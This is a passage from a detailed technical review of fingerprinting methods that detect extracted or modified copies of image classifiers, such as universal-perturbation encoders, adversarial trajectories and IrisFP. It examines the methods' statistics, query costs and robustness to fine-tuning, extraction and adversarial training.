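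An owner cannot run this test on a real suspect, because computing a suspect's UAPs normally requires its weights. In practice, the owner instead takes a UAP of the source model and uses ordinary queries to check whether the suspect reacts to it as the source model does.

### From one perturbation to a fingerprint

The owner first computes a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), v, on the source model. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the UAPs changed the source model's label on more than 80% of pictures. The owner then adds v to n pictures. Peng and colleagues use 100.

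To spread these pictures over different parts of the boundary, they use K-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centers. They sort the source model's last-layer representations of its training pictures into 100 clusters and take one picture from each. A random sample might contain many similar pictures that all test the same part of the boundary.

For any model f, the fingerprint is the list of its outputs before and after the owner adds v:

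F(f, v, x₁, …, xₙ) = [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v)].

Each f(x) is a full set of probabilities. With ten classes and 100 pictures, the fingerprint has 100 × 2 × 10 = 2,000 numbers.

Suppose the source model gives "panda" a probability of 0.97 for a photograph. After the owner adds v, it gives "panda" 0.05 and "gibbon" 0.90. A derived model might go from 0.95 to 0.10 for "panda", with most of the rest on "gibbon". An independent model might only drop from 0.96 to 0.70, or it might switch to "bear". Because v also fools independent models on some pictures, the evidence has to come from the pattern over all 100.

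The outputs for unmodified pictures provide a baseline for each change, but they also make the results harder to interpret. An extracted model has learned to match the source model's outputs on ordinary pictures, so the two may look similar even before the owner adds a perturbation. None of the published ablations (experiments that remove or vary one part of a method) measures how well the unmodified pictures alone would distinguish copies from independently trained models.

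### Training the encoder

Many differences between two fingerprints, each a list of 2,000 numbers, have nothing to do with copying, so Peng and colleagues don't compare the lists directly. They train an encoder, a network that turns each fingerprint into a vector, so that the vectors for the source model and its copies are close together and those for independent models are far away.

They train the encoder on fingerprints from five derived models, five independent models and the source model. Eleven fingerprints are far too few to train a network, so they replace each of the 100 pictures with near neighbours from the same cluster to produce 200 versions, or "views", of each model's fingerprint. The resulting 2,200 training examples still come from only 11 models, so the extra examples cover more variation between pictures but no more of the range of possible independent models.

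The training method is supervised contrastive learning. The source and derived models form one class and the independent models the other. For a batch of fingerprints, with zᵢ as the encoder's vector for fingerprint i, the loss is

L = Σᵢ −(1/|Ψ(i)|) Σ_{p in Ψ(i)} log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σ_{q ≠ i} exp(sim(zᵢ, z_q)/τ) ].

Here sim is cosine similarity, Ψ(i) is the set of other fingerprints in the same class as i, and τ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction compares a fingerprint's similarity to one member of its class with its similarity to every other fingerprint in the batch. The loss is low when fingerprints are similar to others in their class and dissimilar to the rest.

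For example, a fingerprint might share a batch with one fingerprint from its own class and one from the other class, with τ set to 0.5. If its similarity is 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, it adds 0.18 to the loss. It adds 0.69 if the two similarities are equal and 1.78 if they are swapped. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the total loss.

Peng and colleagues compared the contrastive encoder with an autoencoder, a network that learns only to compress and reconstruct its input. The autoencoder also put the source, derived and independent models in separate clusters, but the derived models did not overlap with the source model, and the distances between clusters were uneven. The contrastive encoder mixed the derived models with the source model and put the independent ones on the opposite side.

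To test a suspect, the owner feeds its fingerprint and the source model's through the encoder, which gives vectors a and b, and computes

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The similarity of two models is the average over several fingerprints. This score depends on what the encoder learned from its ten example models, so it doesn't directly measure shared mistakes the way an agreement rate does. An independent model unlike the five used in training could get any score.

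Ten networks are fewer than the 36 that Lukas and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10, but the method is still slow. In timings from *IrisFP*, generating the UAP fingerprint took 4 hours 40 minutes for a ResNet-18 and 7 hours 30 minutes for a vision transformer. IPGuard, an older method that places each input near a decision boundary, took about a minute for either network.

### What the ablations found

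Peng and colleagues varied several parts of their method. The results show which parts matter under the original conditions, where the AUC was 0.98 or higher. In the *IrisFP* retest, however, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.84.

The gap in similarity between derived and independent models grew with the number of pictures until it levelled off at about 70. The default of 100 therefore leaves some margin, and an owner with a limited number of queries could use 30% fewer, apparently without shrinking the gap much.

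The method also works when the suspect does not return full probabilities, as is the case with many services. A gap remained even when the suspect returned only its top label. The gap widened as the suspect returned more probabilities and became stable at three. The top three probabilities added up to 0.9996 on average, so the rest contained almost no information.

To check whether the perturbation has to be universal, the researchers replaced v with a separate adversarial perturbation of about the same size for each picture and retrained the encoder. Scores were less concentrated near 1 for derived models and near 0 for independent models. This supports the argument that global features survive extraction better than local ones. However, the separate perturbations came from DeepFool, a standard attack that finds a short path across one model's boundary. They were not conferrable examples,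 so the experiment does not show that a universal perturbation beats the best fingerprint made from separate ones.

The last experiment tested whether one encoder could protect several models, which would save work for an owner with several products. Peng and colleagues trained an encoder for one Fashion-MNIST model, then used it to compare a second, independently trained source model with ten models derived from it and ten independent ones. The average similarity to the second source model was 0.85 for the derived models and 0.33 for the independent ones.

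The gap was 0.52, compared with at least 0.77 on the same dataset for encoders trained for the source model in question. The paper describes the gap as slightly reduced, but the loss looks larger than that. Even with reuse, the owner would still have to train or collect new models to check the threshold, because the one from the first source model may not suit the second, whose independent models score higher.

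### The cost in queries

Each picture needs two queries, one without the perturbation and one with it. A fingerprint of 100 pictures therefore takes 200 queries. Peng and colleagues recommend up to 20 fingerprints for a verdict, and if each uses different pictures, that makes

20 fingerprints × 100 pictures × 2 = 4,000 queries.

With 70 pictures per fingerprint, the total would be 2,800. Godinot and colleagues found that most of the schemes they compared stopped improving at 50 to 100 queries, far fewer than either number.

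The queries come in pairs that differ by the same secret perturbation. An operator who logs them could find the perturbation by subtracting one picture from the other in two pairs and seeing that the results nearly match. The operator could then refuse any further picture that contains it. An owner can make this harder by mixing the queries with ordinary traffic and spreading them over several accounts, or by using different pictures for the two halves of the fingerprint, although nobody trained the encoder on that last variant in the published experiments.

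### What the t-test measures

Peng and colleagues use the similarities to decide whether a suspect is derived from the owner's model. They apply a two-sample t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to compare the similarity scores of 20 fingerprints of the suspect with scores from independent models. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's average is lower than that of the independent models. If the test rejects this at the 5% level, the owner declares the suspect derived. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

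Peng and colleagues repeated the test 30 times for each kind of model. It rejected the hypothesis for all derived models, with average p-values of about 10⁻⁹ or less. For independent models, the average p-values were 0.16 or higher. From these results, they claim a confidence above 99.99% with 20 fingerprints.

A p-value of 10⁻⁹ does not mean that the risk of accusing an innocent party is one in a billion. The 20 scores all come from one suspect and vary because each fingerprint uses different pictures. The p-value measures how easily that variation could produce the observed difference. It accounts for variation between independent models only through the few in the comparison group. The 20 scores are also not fully independent evidence, since the published algorithm uses the same perturbation v and encoder for all of them. If v happens to transfer unusually well to an innocent suspect,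 it raises all 20 scores together.

The published averages show that independent models do differ. On CIFAR-10 their average similarity to the source model ranged from 0.05 for ResNet networks to 0.30 for GoogLeNet networks. Suppose that an owner's comparison models average 0.15, that an innocent suspect averages 0.30, and that scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.17. With 20 scores in each group, the standard error of the difference is

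0.17 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.054.

The difference of 0.15 is about 2.8 standard errors, giving a one-sided p-value of about 0.004, so the test would wrongly conclude that this innocent model was derived from the owner's. Collecting 80 scores per group instead would halve the standard error and reduce the p-value to below one in a million, but only because the suspect's 0.30 would be measured more precisely.

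The similarity score is better evidence than the p-value. Derived CIFAR-10 models in the same experiments averaged about 0.99, so an owner who looked at the score would be less likely to make this mistake.

A p-value that instead counts each model as one observation is simple to compute. If the suspect scores higher than N independent models that were not used to train the encoder, the smallest p-value the owner can claim is 1/(N + 1). Peng and colleagues trained 40 independent models for CIFAR-10 and used five for the encoder, which leaves 35 and a minimum of 1/36, or about 0.028. An owner would need 9,999 independent models to support a confidence of 99.99% this way, and the suspect would have to be comparable to them in architecture, data and training.

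## Which kinds of copying the fingerprints survive

A copy made by lightly changing the source model's weights keeps most of the model's errors, but one made by training a new network can lose most of them, depending on the training method.

The two founding studies use different scales, so an 88% agreement rate from Lukas and colleagues is not equivalent to a similarity score of 0.88 from Peng and colleagues' encoder.

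### Changed weights

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned either the last layer alone or all the layers of the source model, each with and without first resetting the last layer to random weights. The fingerprint survived all four kinds of fine-tuning, and it also survived pruning.

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label from the earlier layers' features. If a thief retrains only this layer, the network still computes the same features. A perturbation that makes a panda image's features resemble a gibbon's will still do so, and the new last layer will probably still give "gibbon" the highest score. Training all the layers can change the features too, but it starts from the source model's weights and usually ends near them.

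Peng and colleagues extracted copies of a Fashion-MNIST classifier and then modified the copies rather than the classifier itself, so each suspect model was two steps away from the original. They fine-tuned some copies for ten iterations on test-set images, pruned others at rates from 20% to 60%, and quantised a third group, storing each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number.

All the modified copies kept a similarity above 0.88, while independent models trained on the same dataset averaged at most 0.11. Ten iterations is a short run, however, so the result is weak evidence about copies that a thief fine-tunes for much longer.

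Quantisation should do little damage, because it moves each weight only slightly. If a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, 8-bit quantisation divides that range into 255 steps of about 0.004, so rounding shifts a weight by at most 0.002. These shifts go in both directions and partly cancel out. But the experimental evidence is thin, because Lukas and colleagues did not test quantisation, and the Fashion-MNIST networks had only two to four convolutional layers.

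*Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) later also found that the fingerprints mostly survive changes to a copy's weights. On CIFAR-10, conferrable examples had an AUC of 1.00 for fine-tuned copies and 0.95 for pruned ones.

### Copies trained on the source model's answers

Extraction is a harder test for a fingerprint. In the simplest form, which Lukas and colleagues call retraining, the attacker trains a new network on the labels the source model gives to a set of pictures. They also tried three extraction attacks from earlier research: one uses the source model's full probabilities instead of its top label, one generates synthetic queries, and one sends pictures from an unrelated domain.

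The source model classified 89.30% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Some copies had a different architecture, and some were trained on CINIC, a larger dataset that has the same ten classes but consists mostly of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The fingerprint survived all these variations, so a copy can inherit the source model's errors without sharing its architecture or training on its owner's pictures.

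The fingerprint survives extraction even with unrelated pictures. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are all animals or vehicles, so a photograph of a guitar has no correct label among them. The source model still assigns it one, and which one depends entirely on where the model's decision boundaries lie. A copy trained on many such answers learns about those boundaries and almost nothing that an independent model would also learn. This favours the owner. An ordinary photograph of a frog is less informative because the source model gives it the correct label, "frog".

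On ImageNet32, when no pixel value could change by more than 0.15, retrained copies agreed with the source model on 76% to 99% of the fingerprint, and independent models agreed with it on 34% to 61%. Only 15 percentage points separated the least similar copy from the most similar independent model.

That margin is narrow for a short fingerprint. Suppose the owner uses 100 inputs and sets the threshold halfway between the two groups, at 68.5%. For a copy with a long-run agreement rate of 76%, the measured rate would typically vary by about four points by chance, so roughly one test in 25 would miss the copy. For an independent model with a long-run rate of 61%, about one test in 16 would wrongly identify it as a copy. Using 400 inputs would halve the chance variation and make both errors rare.

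The ImageNet32 results also show that an owner cannot reuse one task's threshold for another. At the same perturbation limit, the CIFAR-10 threshold was 87%, which would miss the ImageNet32 copy that agreed on 76%. Independent models agree less on ImageNet32 than on CIFAR-10, where they averaged 75% at this limit. This is probably because ImageNet32 has many more labels, which gives two unrelated networks more possible wrong answers.

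Guan and colleagues got weaker results on extracted copies than the founding study did. On CIFAR-10, their AUC was 0.83 for copies trained on the original model's top labels and 0.90 for copies trained on its probabilities.

### Similarity scores for universal perturbations

Peng and colleagues made all the derived models in their main experiments by extraction, with the attacker sending natural and synthetic images to the source model over several rounds. Every copy had a different architecture from the source model. The source was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For each of these datasets, the researchers made ten copies and ten independent models in each of four other architectures.

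The table gives average similarity to the source model and average accuracy on test pictures. The source model's accuracy was 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.7% on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset and architecture | Similarity, copies | Similarity, independent models | Accuracy, copies | Accuracy, independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 88.6% | 92.3% |
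| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.30 | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 89.6% | 91.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 43.5% | 47.5% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 43.9% | 49.5% |
| TinyImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.73 | 0.24 | 35.2% | 45.6% |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 41.1% | 54.1% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the architecture barely affected the copies' scores. It mattered more for the independent models, whose average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. ResNet-34 had the lowest average, but the researchers had trained the encoder on that architecture, so its score partly reflects that training. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the copying, since the copies were about as accurate as the source model and the GoogLeNet copies were slightly more accurate.

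Fashion-MNIST gave similar results over a wider range of training methods. The researchers combined four small architectures with three optimisers and trained ten copies and ten independent models for each combination. Average scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.999 for copies and from almost zero to 0.11 for independent models. The lowest average for copies came from a design with dropout, larger filters and a different activation function from the source model's, trained with stochastic gradient descent. The same design averaged 0.95 with the other two optimisers. In this experiment, a thief's choice of training method could lower the score somewhat, but not enough to hide the copy.

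The AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on TinyImageNet. IPGuard, the older boundary method, scored 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 on the same datasets.

Single fingerprints are less reliable on TinyImageNet than these averages suggest. The scores for GoogLeNet copies averaged 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If they follow a normal distribution, about one in eleven falls below 0.51, halfway between the lowest average for copies and the highest for independent models. Averaging several fingerprints reduces this problem.

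Peng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on TinyImageNet to poor extraction, since a copy that has learned less from the source model should resemble it less. To test how much this matters, they stopped extraction early and made 20 copies at each of several recovery rates. The recovery rate is the share of the source model's performance that a copy reaches. At the lowest rate, 0.78, a copy of a model with 90% accuracy would have about 70% accuracy, yet the average similarity was still 0.88. Peng and colleagues suggest that a copy learns the overall layout of the decision boundaries first and the local details later.

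Given that result, poor extraction does not fully explain the low similarity on TinyImageNet. The ResNet-34 copies there reached about 91% of the source model's accuracy, well above 78%, yet their similarity was only 0.75. The DenseNet copies were less accurate than the ResNet and VGG copies but had the highest similarity. The number of classes may also matter. With 200 classes, 100 pictures and two outputs per picture, a fingerprint has 40,000 numbers, compared with 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and the encoder learns from only 11 networks in either case. The 100 pictures can also cover at most half of the classes.

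### When the errors stop coming from the source model

In these experiments, the fingerprint survives as long as the copy's errors come from the source model. The owner has weaker evidence when the copy also learns from something else.

Sharing training data with the source model was not enough to reproduce its universal-perturbation fingerprint. Peng and colleagues trained 20 independent Fashion-MNIST models on data that overlapped with the source model's by 0% to 90%, with labels that did not come from the source model. The models' similarity to the source model did not rise with the overlap.

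True labels, by contrast, directly reduce the source model's influence on the copy. Lukas and colleagues found that their fingerprint no longer identified a copy when more than half of its training labels were true ones.

By then, little of the source model's influence is left, as a rough calculation shows. The CIFAR-10 source model mislabels about 107 of every 1,000 pictures it has not seen before. A copy trained on its top labels for 1,000 such pictures therefore learns about 107 wrong labels and 893 correct ones, which an independent model could learn from the true labels. If the attacker has true labels for half of the pictures, only about 54 mistakes remain. These mistakes are the only labels that distinguish the copy's training from an independent model's, and they don't directly determine how the copy answers the fingerprint inputs, which are not among these pictures.

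A model that gets half its labels from the source model still counts as derived from it under the definition Lukas and colleagues use. A competitor with a large labelled dataset could realistically use the source model only to label the rest of its data, which would save much of the labelling cost and leave the owner without evidence.

Transfer learning adapts a network trained for one task to another, which takes less data than training from random weights. The fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues similarly failed to survive transfer learning when the attacker used CIFAR-10 data, but it did survive when the attacker did not have the owner's dataset.

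There are two plausible reasons for the difference. One is that the adapted network already has features from its earlier training, which didn't involve the source model. The other is that a classifier usually labels nearly all of its own training pictures correctly, so its answers on the owner's data contain few mistakes for a copy to learn. It makes more mistakes on other pictures, and the copy learns more of them. The published results don't separate these two effects.

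Someone can also use transfer learning to adapt the stolen model to a new task. If a classifier of animals and vehicles is adapted to recognise plant diseases, it can no longer answer "gibbon", no matter how many of the original weights it keeps. As Guan and colleagues point out, a test that counts matching labels cannot be run because the target label no longer exists. The encoder for universal perturbations would have the same problem, because its input must be the probabilities of the source model's classes in a fixed order.

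### Adversarial training

Adversarial training removes the errors that the fingerprint relies on, even when the person using it isn't trying to remove a fingerprint. When Lukas and colleagues trained a copy this way from scratch, it agreed with the source model on only about 15% of the fingerprint. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.75%, slightly higher than the source model's 89.30%. However, adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because it generates new adversarial examples throughout.

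The 15% is far below the average for independent models in the same study (42% to 75%, depending on the size of the perturbation), so a copy of this kind looks less suspicious than a typical independent model. Unusually low agreement is not reliable evidence of copying either, because honest developers also use adversarial training to protect their models against attacks, and their models should agree less with the source model for the same reason.

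Peng and colleagues got a much more reassuring result. They took Fashion-MNIST copies they had extracted and trained them further on adversarial examples, 128 at a time, for up to 270 iterations. After about 120 iterations, the similarity began to fall from 0.99 towards 0.89, which is still high. By 270 iterations, they could no longer see a gap between copies and independent models, but the copies' accuracy had dropped by 17 percentage points. Fashion-MNIST copies in the study started at 87% to 88% accuracy, so such a drop would leave them at about 70%. The researchers conclude that an attacker could not escape detection without ruining the stolen model.

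The two experiments differ in several respects, and any of them could account for the different outcomes:

- Lukas and colleagues' network met adversarial examples from the start and may never have acquired the source model's errors. The Fashion-MNIST copies already had them and had to unlearn them.
- The Fashion-MNIST copies saw at most 270 × 128 = 34,560 adversarial examples, which is little more than one pass through the half of the training set that the source model had used. A longer run might have cost less accuracy by giving the network time to recover.
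- According to Guan and colleagues, the adversarial training in the conferrable-example study used true labels. If so, part of the drop to 15% comes from the labels.
- An agreement rate counts only answers to altered pictures. The encoder also uses the outputs for unaltered ones, so its similarity score may remain high after the perturbation has stopped working, and fall only when the copy loses accuracy.

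Later experiments suggest that the dilemma is not general. Guan and colleagues applied adversarial training after extraction, using only the source model's labels. The AUC of conferrable examples on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, while the copies lost between 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. *IrisFP* reports that, after adversarial training, universal perturbations had an AUC of 0.72 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.41 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.35 on CIFAR-10. Values below 0.5 mean that copies tended to score lower than independent models, the opposite of what the test assumes. Peng and colleagues tried adversarial training only on Fashion-MNIST, the dataset where the fingerprint did best of these three.

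### Recognising the queries

Lukas and colleagues trained a detector to recognise fingerprint queries, but its AUC was at most 0.67 for small perturbations, so it would catch few of them in practice. If its scores for ordinary and fingerprint pictures follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.67 means that a threshold flagging 5% of ordinary pictures catches about 15% of fingerprint pictures. A service that handles a million queries a day would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them while catching about 15 of an owner's 100 fingerprint queries.

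Even so, flagging 15 inputs can change a close result. If a copy would have matched on 88 of 100 inputs and its operator answers the flagged ones with random labels, expected matches fall to about 76, just above the 75% threshold for CIFAR-10. For a copy that would have matched on 80, they fall to about 70, and the copy goes undetected.

The low detection rate also doesn't apply to every result in the study. The agreement rates for ImageNet32 come from a perturbation limit of 0.15, the largest used on CIFAR-10. Larger perturbations are more visible, so a fingerprint with the ImageNet32 agreement rates may be easier to detect. Peng and colleagues published no comparable test for universal perturbations.

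## Later designs that combine several inputs or select them by test

Much of the later research on fingerprints deals with the tradeoff between uniqueness and robustness. Inputs farther from a decision boundary are more likely to keep working as fingerprints after the model is modified, but they are less specific to that model.

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) placed each input near a single boundary. Points where several boundaries meet are even more sensitive, and other researchers use them to detect tampering because almost any change to the weights changes the answers there. An owner looking for disguised copies needs answers that survive such changes, so MarginFinger (2024) sets each input at a controlled distance from the boundary. Neither method did well when Yang and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, where IPGuard had an AUC of 0.72 and MarginFinger 0.67.

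Later designs try to ease this conflict by combining several inputs, by testing candidates on both copies and independent models, or by calculating a suitable distance for each input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers* that evaluations usually focus on robustness and neglect how accurately a few inputs can identify one model among many.

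### Chains of pictures that cross several boundaries

*United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces single inputs with chains of pictures called adversarial trajectories. Its method, ADV-TRA, makes each chain by changing an ordinary picture in small steps until it is some way past the boundary with another class. If fine-tuning shifts the boundary a little, only the pictures nearest to it get a different label.

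Each step follows the rule

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − sᵢ · sign(∇L(f, xᵢ, t)).

Here f is the source model, t is the target label and L is a loss that falls as f's output moves towards t. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, so every pixel changes by the same amount, sᵢ.

Xu and colleagues adjust the step sizes until the last picture in the chain is the first to get the target label. With a fixed step size, one picture might reach the boundary in three steps and another in thirty. They also push each step towards 0.9 times the length of the previous one, which places the pictures closer together near the boundary. The chain then continues past the boundary with the same steps in reverse order. A new chain starts from the last picture and heads for a third class, and so on. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they took two steps on each side of a boundary and joined ten such chains,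 for a total of 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 pictures per trajectory.

To compare a suspect with the source model, the owner computes the mutation rate, the share of pictures in a trajectory that the two models label differently. A trajectory counts as a match when the rate is below 0.5, and the owner bases the verdict on how many of 100 trajectories match. A model that guessed among ten labels would have a mutation rate of about 0.9, although Xu and colleagues describe 0.5 as equivalent to random guessing. The 0.5 threshold still suited their CIFAR-10 models, with average mutation rates between 0.03 and 0.39 for the various kinds of copies and between 0.71 and 0.79 for independent models.

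The experiment used 50 copies and 50 independent models on CIFAR-10. On average, each kind of copy matched the source model on at least 61% of trajectories, and each kind of independent model on at most 14%. Conferrable examples did much worse in the same experiment. Some adversarially trained copies matched on only 16% of them, while independent models with the source model's architecture and training data matched on 56%.

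The AUC for trajectories was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.96 on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues also report detecting every CIFAR-10 copy at a 1% false positive rate. With only 50 independent models, a single false alarm would be a 2% rate, so the 1% figure just means that there were none.

Much of the improvement came from crossing several boundaries. Trajectories between two classes could do worse than universal perturbations, but the detection rate rose sharply as the number of classes grew from two to six. Longer chains helped up to a point, but with 320 pictures the steps became so small that some trajectories got stuck before crossing a boundary, and the AUC fell to 0.94.

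Extracted copies were harder to detect than copies with changed weights. The hardest to detect came from an attack that used synthetic pictures and only the source model's top labels. For these copies, the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1.0 for a perfect test, was 0.67 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on ImageNet. All the extracted models had the source model's architecture, so the experiment doesn't cover copies with other architectures.

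ADV-TRA needs no additional networks to make a fingerprint. This saves training, but the owner has no way to discard trajectories that independent models happen to share. It also uses many queries: 100 trajectories of 40 pictures each require 4,000. Yang and colleagues later tested ADV-TRA on their larger set of CIFAR-10 models and measured an AUC of 0.88.

### Selecting pictures by test

Testing candidates on other models began with the Conferrable Ensemble Method, in which Lukas and colleagues kept only examples with a high conferrability score. In *NaturalFinger*, Yang and Lai (2023) applied the same principle to pictures without a hidden perturbation. They used a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into realistic pictures, and adjusted the numbers until eight derived models gave one label and eight independent models gave another. One of the resulting pictures showed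 a green bird, which the derived models labelled "bird" and the independent models labelled "frog".

The researchers then applied image transformations to each picture and kept it only if all 16 models still gave their assigned labels. This test is about as strict as the cut-off for conferrability. Because the pictures are not adversarial examples, training a copy to resist small perturbations is not particularly likely to change its answers. In Yang and Lai's experiments, adversarial training reduced the match rate only slightly.

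They tested the method on 154 models and report a score of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for MetaV, the next best method. The score is the lower of the share of copies caught and the share of independent models cleared, averaged over all possible thresholds. The source and independent models were trained on different halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, which probably made them easier to tell apart than two models trained on the same data.

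### Groups of five near the meeting point of all boundaries

*IrisFP*, from March 2026, combines groups of inputs with selection by test. It places its pictures near the point where all the source model's decision boundaries meet, but slightly inside one class region. For a classifier with C labels, the owner chooses a target label at random and aims for these probabilities:

p(target) = 1/C + τ

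p(any other label) = (1 − 1/C − τ) / (C − 1)

The constant τ sets how far the target leads. On CIFAR-10, C is 10 and τ is 0.2, so the target gets 0.30 and each of the other nine labels gets 0.70/9, or about 0.078. The owner changes the pixels to minimise

L = KL(f(x + δ) ‖ p) + λ‖δ‖₁,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the source model's probabilities are from the intended ones. The second term keeps the perturbation δ small.

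At an ordinary boundary, two labels are almost tied, for instance at 0.51 and 0.49, and a small change in the model can reverse them. Near the point where all the boundaries meet, a picture is still close to every boundary, but the target label can lead each of the others by 0.22. *IrisFP* presents this position as a way to gain robustness without losing uniqueness, although nine other labels can then overtake the target instead of one. The experiments suggest that the position adds little by itself. Pictures placed this way, without the method's other steps, had an AUC of 0.691 on CIFAR-10, about the same as IPGuard's 0.675 in the same study.

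Each such picture is the "seed" for a group of five. The owner makes variants by adding further small perturbations, each with its own random target label. The five pictures look almost the same to a person, but the source model gives them their target labels. An independent model is more likely to give all five the same label. If it does, and the five target labels are all different, it can match at most one of them, or 20%.

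The owner next tests every group on nine derived and nine independent models. The derived models comprise three fine-tuned, three distilled and three adversarially trained copies. The independent models have three architectures, with three networks of each. For each group of pictures, the owner finds the mean match rate μ and the standard deviation σ within each family of models, then computes Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are relative to their spread:

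d = (μ_derived − μ_independent) / √((σ²_derived + σ²_independent) / 2).

The owner keeps the 40 groups with the highest d and gives each its own threshold:

θ = (μ_derived/σ_derived + μ_independent/σ_independent) / (1/σ_derived + 1/σ_independent).

The following table compares two candidate groups, using invented numbers. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Candidate | Match rate, derived models | Match rate, independent models | Cohen's d | Threshold |
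|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.20) | 3.8 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 (0.30) | 0.20 (0.30) | 2.0 | 0.50 |

For candidate A, the calculation is

d = (0.80 − 0.20) / √((0.10² + 0.20²) / 2) = 0.60 / 0.158 ≈ 3.8

θ = (0.80/0.10 + 0.20/0.20) / (1/0.10 + 1/0.20) = 9/15 = 0.60.

The threshold is two standard deviations below the derived models' mean and two above the independent models' mean, so it is closer to the mean of the family whose results vary less. A suspect model that gives the expected label on three of the five pictures scores 0.60 and matches this group.

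If the owner could keep only one candidate, it would be A, because the models within each family behave more alike on it. Conferrability would not distinguish between the two candidates, because both score 0.80 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64 when these match rates replace the transfer rates. Cohen's d also compares copies with independent models, but it gives a lower score when models within a family vary more.

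To decide whether a suspect model is a copy, the owner counts how many of the 40 groups it matches. Accuracy was highest with a cut-off between 45% and 50% of the groups. The test takes 200 queries and needs only the suspect's top label for each.

Ablations on CIFAR-10 measured how much the tests on other models contribute. Selecting the best seeds raised the AUC from 0.691 to 0.748. Using groups of five with selection and a single threshold gave 0.812. Giving each group its own threshold raised this to 0.893, a slightly larger gain than from grouping. Group size also matters. On CIFAR-100, with the number of queries fixed at 200, the AUC was 0.872 for 100 pairs, 0.916 for 40 groups of five, and 0.842 for 10 groups of 20.

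Including adversarially trained copies in the selection is a sensible response to the failures of earlier fingerprints, because the owner can discard groups that stop working on such copies. It also makes the published tests somewhat easier, because half of the test copies came from the same three kinds of modification as the copies used for selection. The other half came from pruning, or from fine-tuning after pruning or adding noise, which the owner would also have foreseen.

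Nine models are also a small sample. If match rates are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from nine values is typically off by about a quarter, so the ranking by Cohen's d is approximate. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of models per family from one to twelve raised the AUC from 0.792 to 0.918, and most of the gain came from the first six.

### Calculating the distance from the boundary

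The four researchers behind *IrisFP* also developed an analytical method, AnaFP, which uses copies and independent models to calculate how far each input should lie beyond a boundary. Yang and colleagues begin with an "anchor", a training picture that the source model labels correctly and with high confidence. They find the smallest perturbation δ that changes the model's label, then extend it in the same direction:

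fingerprint input = x + τδ, with τ > 1.

In this method τ is a stretch factor, unrelated to the constant in the previous design. A value of 1 puts the picture exactly on the boundary, and a larger value moves it further into the new class region. Yang and colleagues derive a range for it:

1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖).

The lower limit is for robustness to changes in the source model. A logit is the raw score a classifier gives a label before computing probabilities. Suppose that modifying the source model changes any logit by at most ε. In the worst case, the target label's logit falls by ε and the original label's rises by ε, so the target needs a lead of more than 2ε. The picture lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ past the boundary, and the target's lead grows by about c per unit of distance beyond it, so the lead is about (τ − 1)c‖δ‖. Requiring this to exceed 2ε gives the lower limit.

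The upper limit on τ ensures uniqueness, meaning that independent models don't match the fingerprint. Let m be the smallest logit lead that any independent model gives the correct label on the original picture, and L the fastest rate at which these models' logits can change with distance. The fingerprint input is τ‖δ‖ away from the original picture, so the lead can shrink by at most 2Lτ‖δ‖. If that is less than m, every independent model still gives the correct label. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an independent model that gives a wrong label other than the fingerprint's doesn't match either.

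As an invented example, let ‖δ‖ = 0.5, ε = 1, c = 8, m = 6 and L = 3. The lower limit is 1 + 2/(8 × 0.5) = 1.5 and the upper limit is 6/(2 × 3 × 0.5) = 2. A stretch factor of 1.75 is midway between them. If modifications could change the logits by 2 instead of 1, the lower limit would also be 2, and the owner would have to discard this anchor because no stretch factor would satisfy both requirements.

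In practice ε depends on where the fingerprint input lies, so the lower limit changes with τ. Yang and colleagues try 500 values of τ for each anchor and choose the one farthest from its nearer limit. They require confident anchors because the upper limit rises with m. In one test on CIFAR-10, anchors with a lead below 2.5 produced no usable fingerprints, those between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those of 5 or more produced 57.

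The guarantee would hold only if ε, m and L covered every possible copy and every possible independent model. The researchers estimate them from six models of each kind, and even then the strictest values leave no usable fingerprints. They therefore use quantiles. A setting of 0.3/0.7, for example, takes a value of m that about 30% of the independent models fall below and a value of L that about 30% exceed. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

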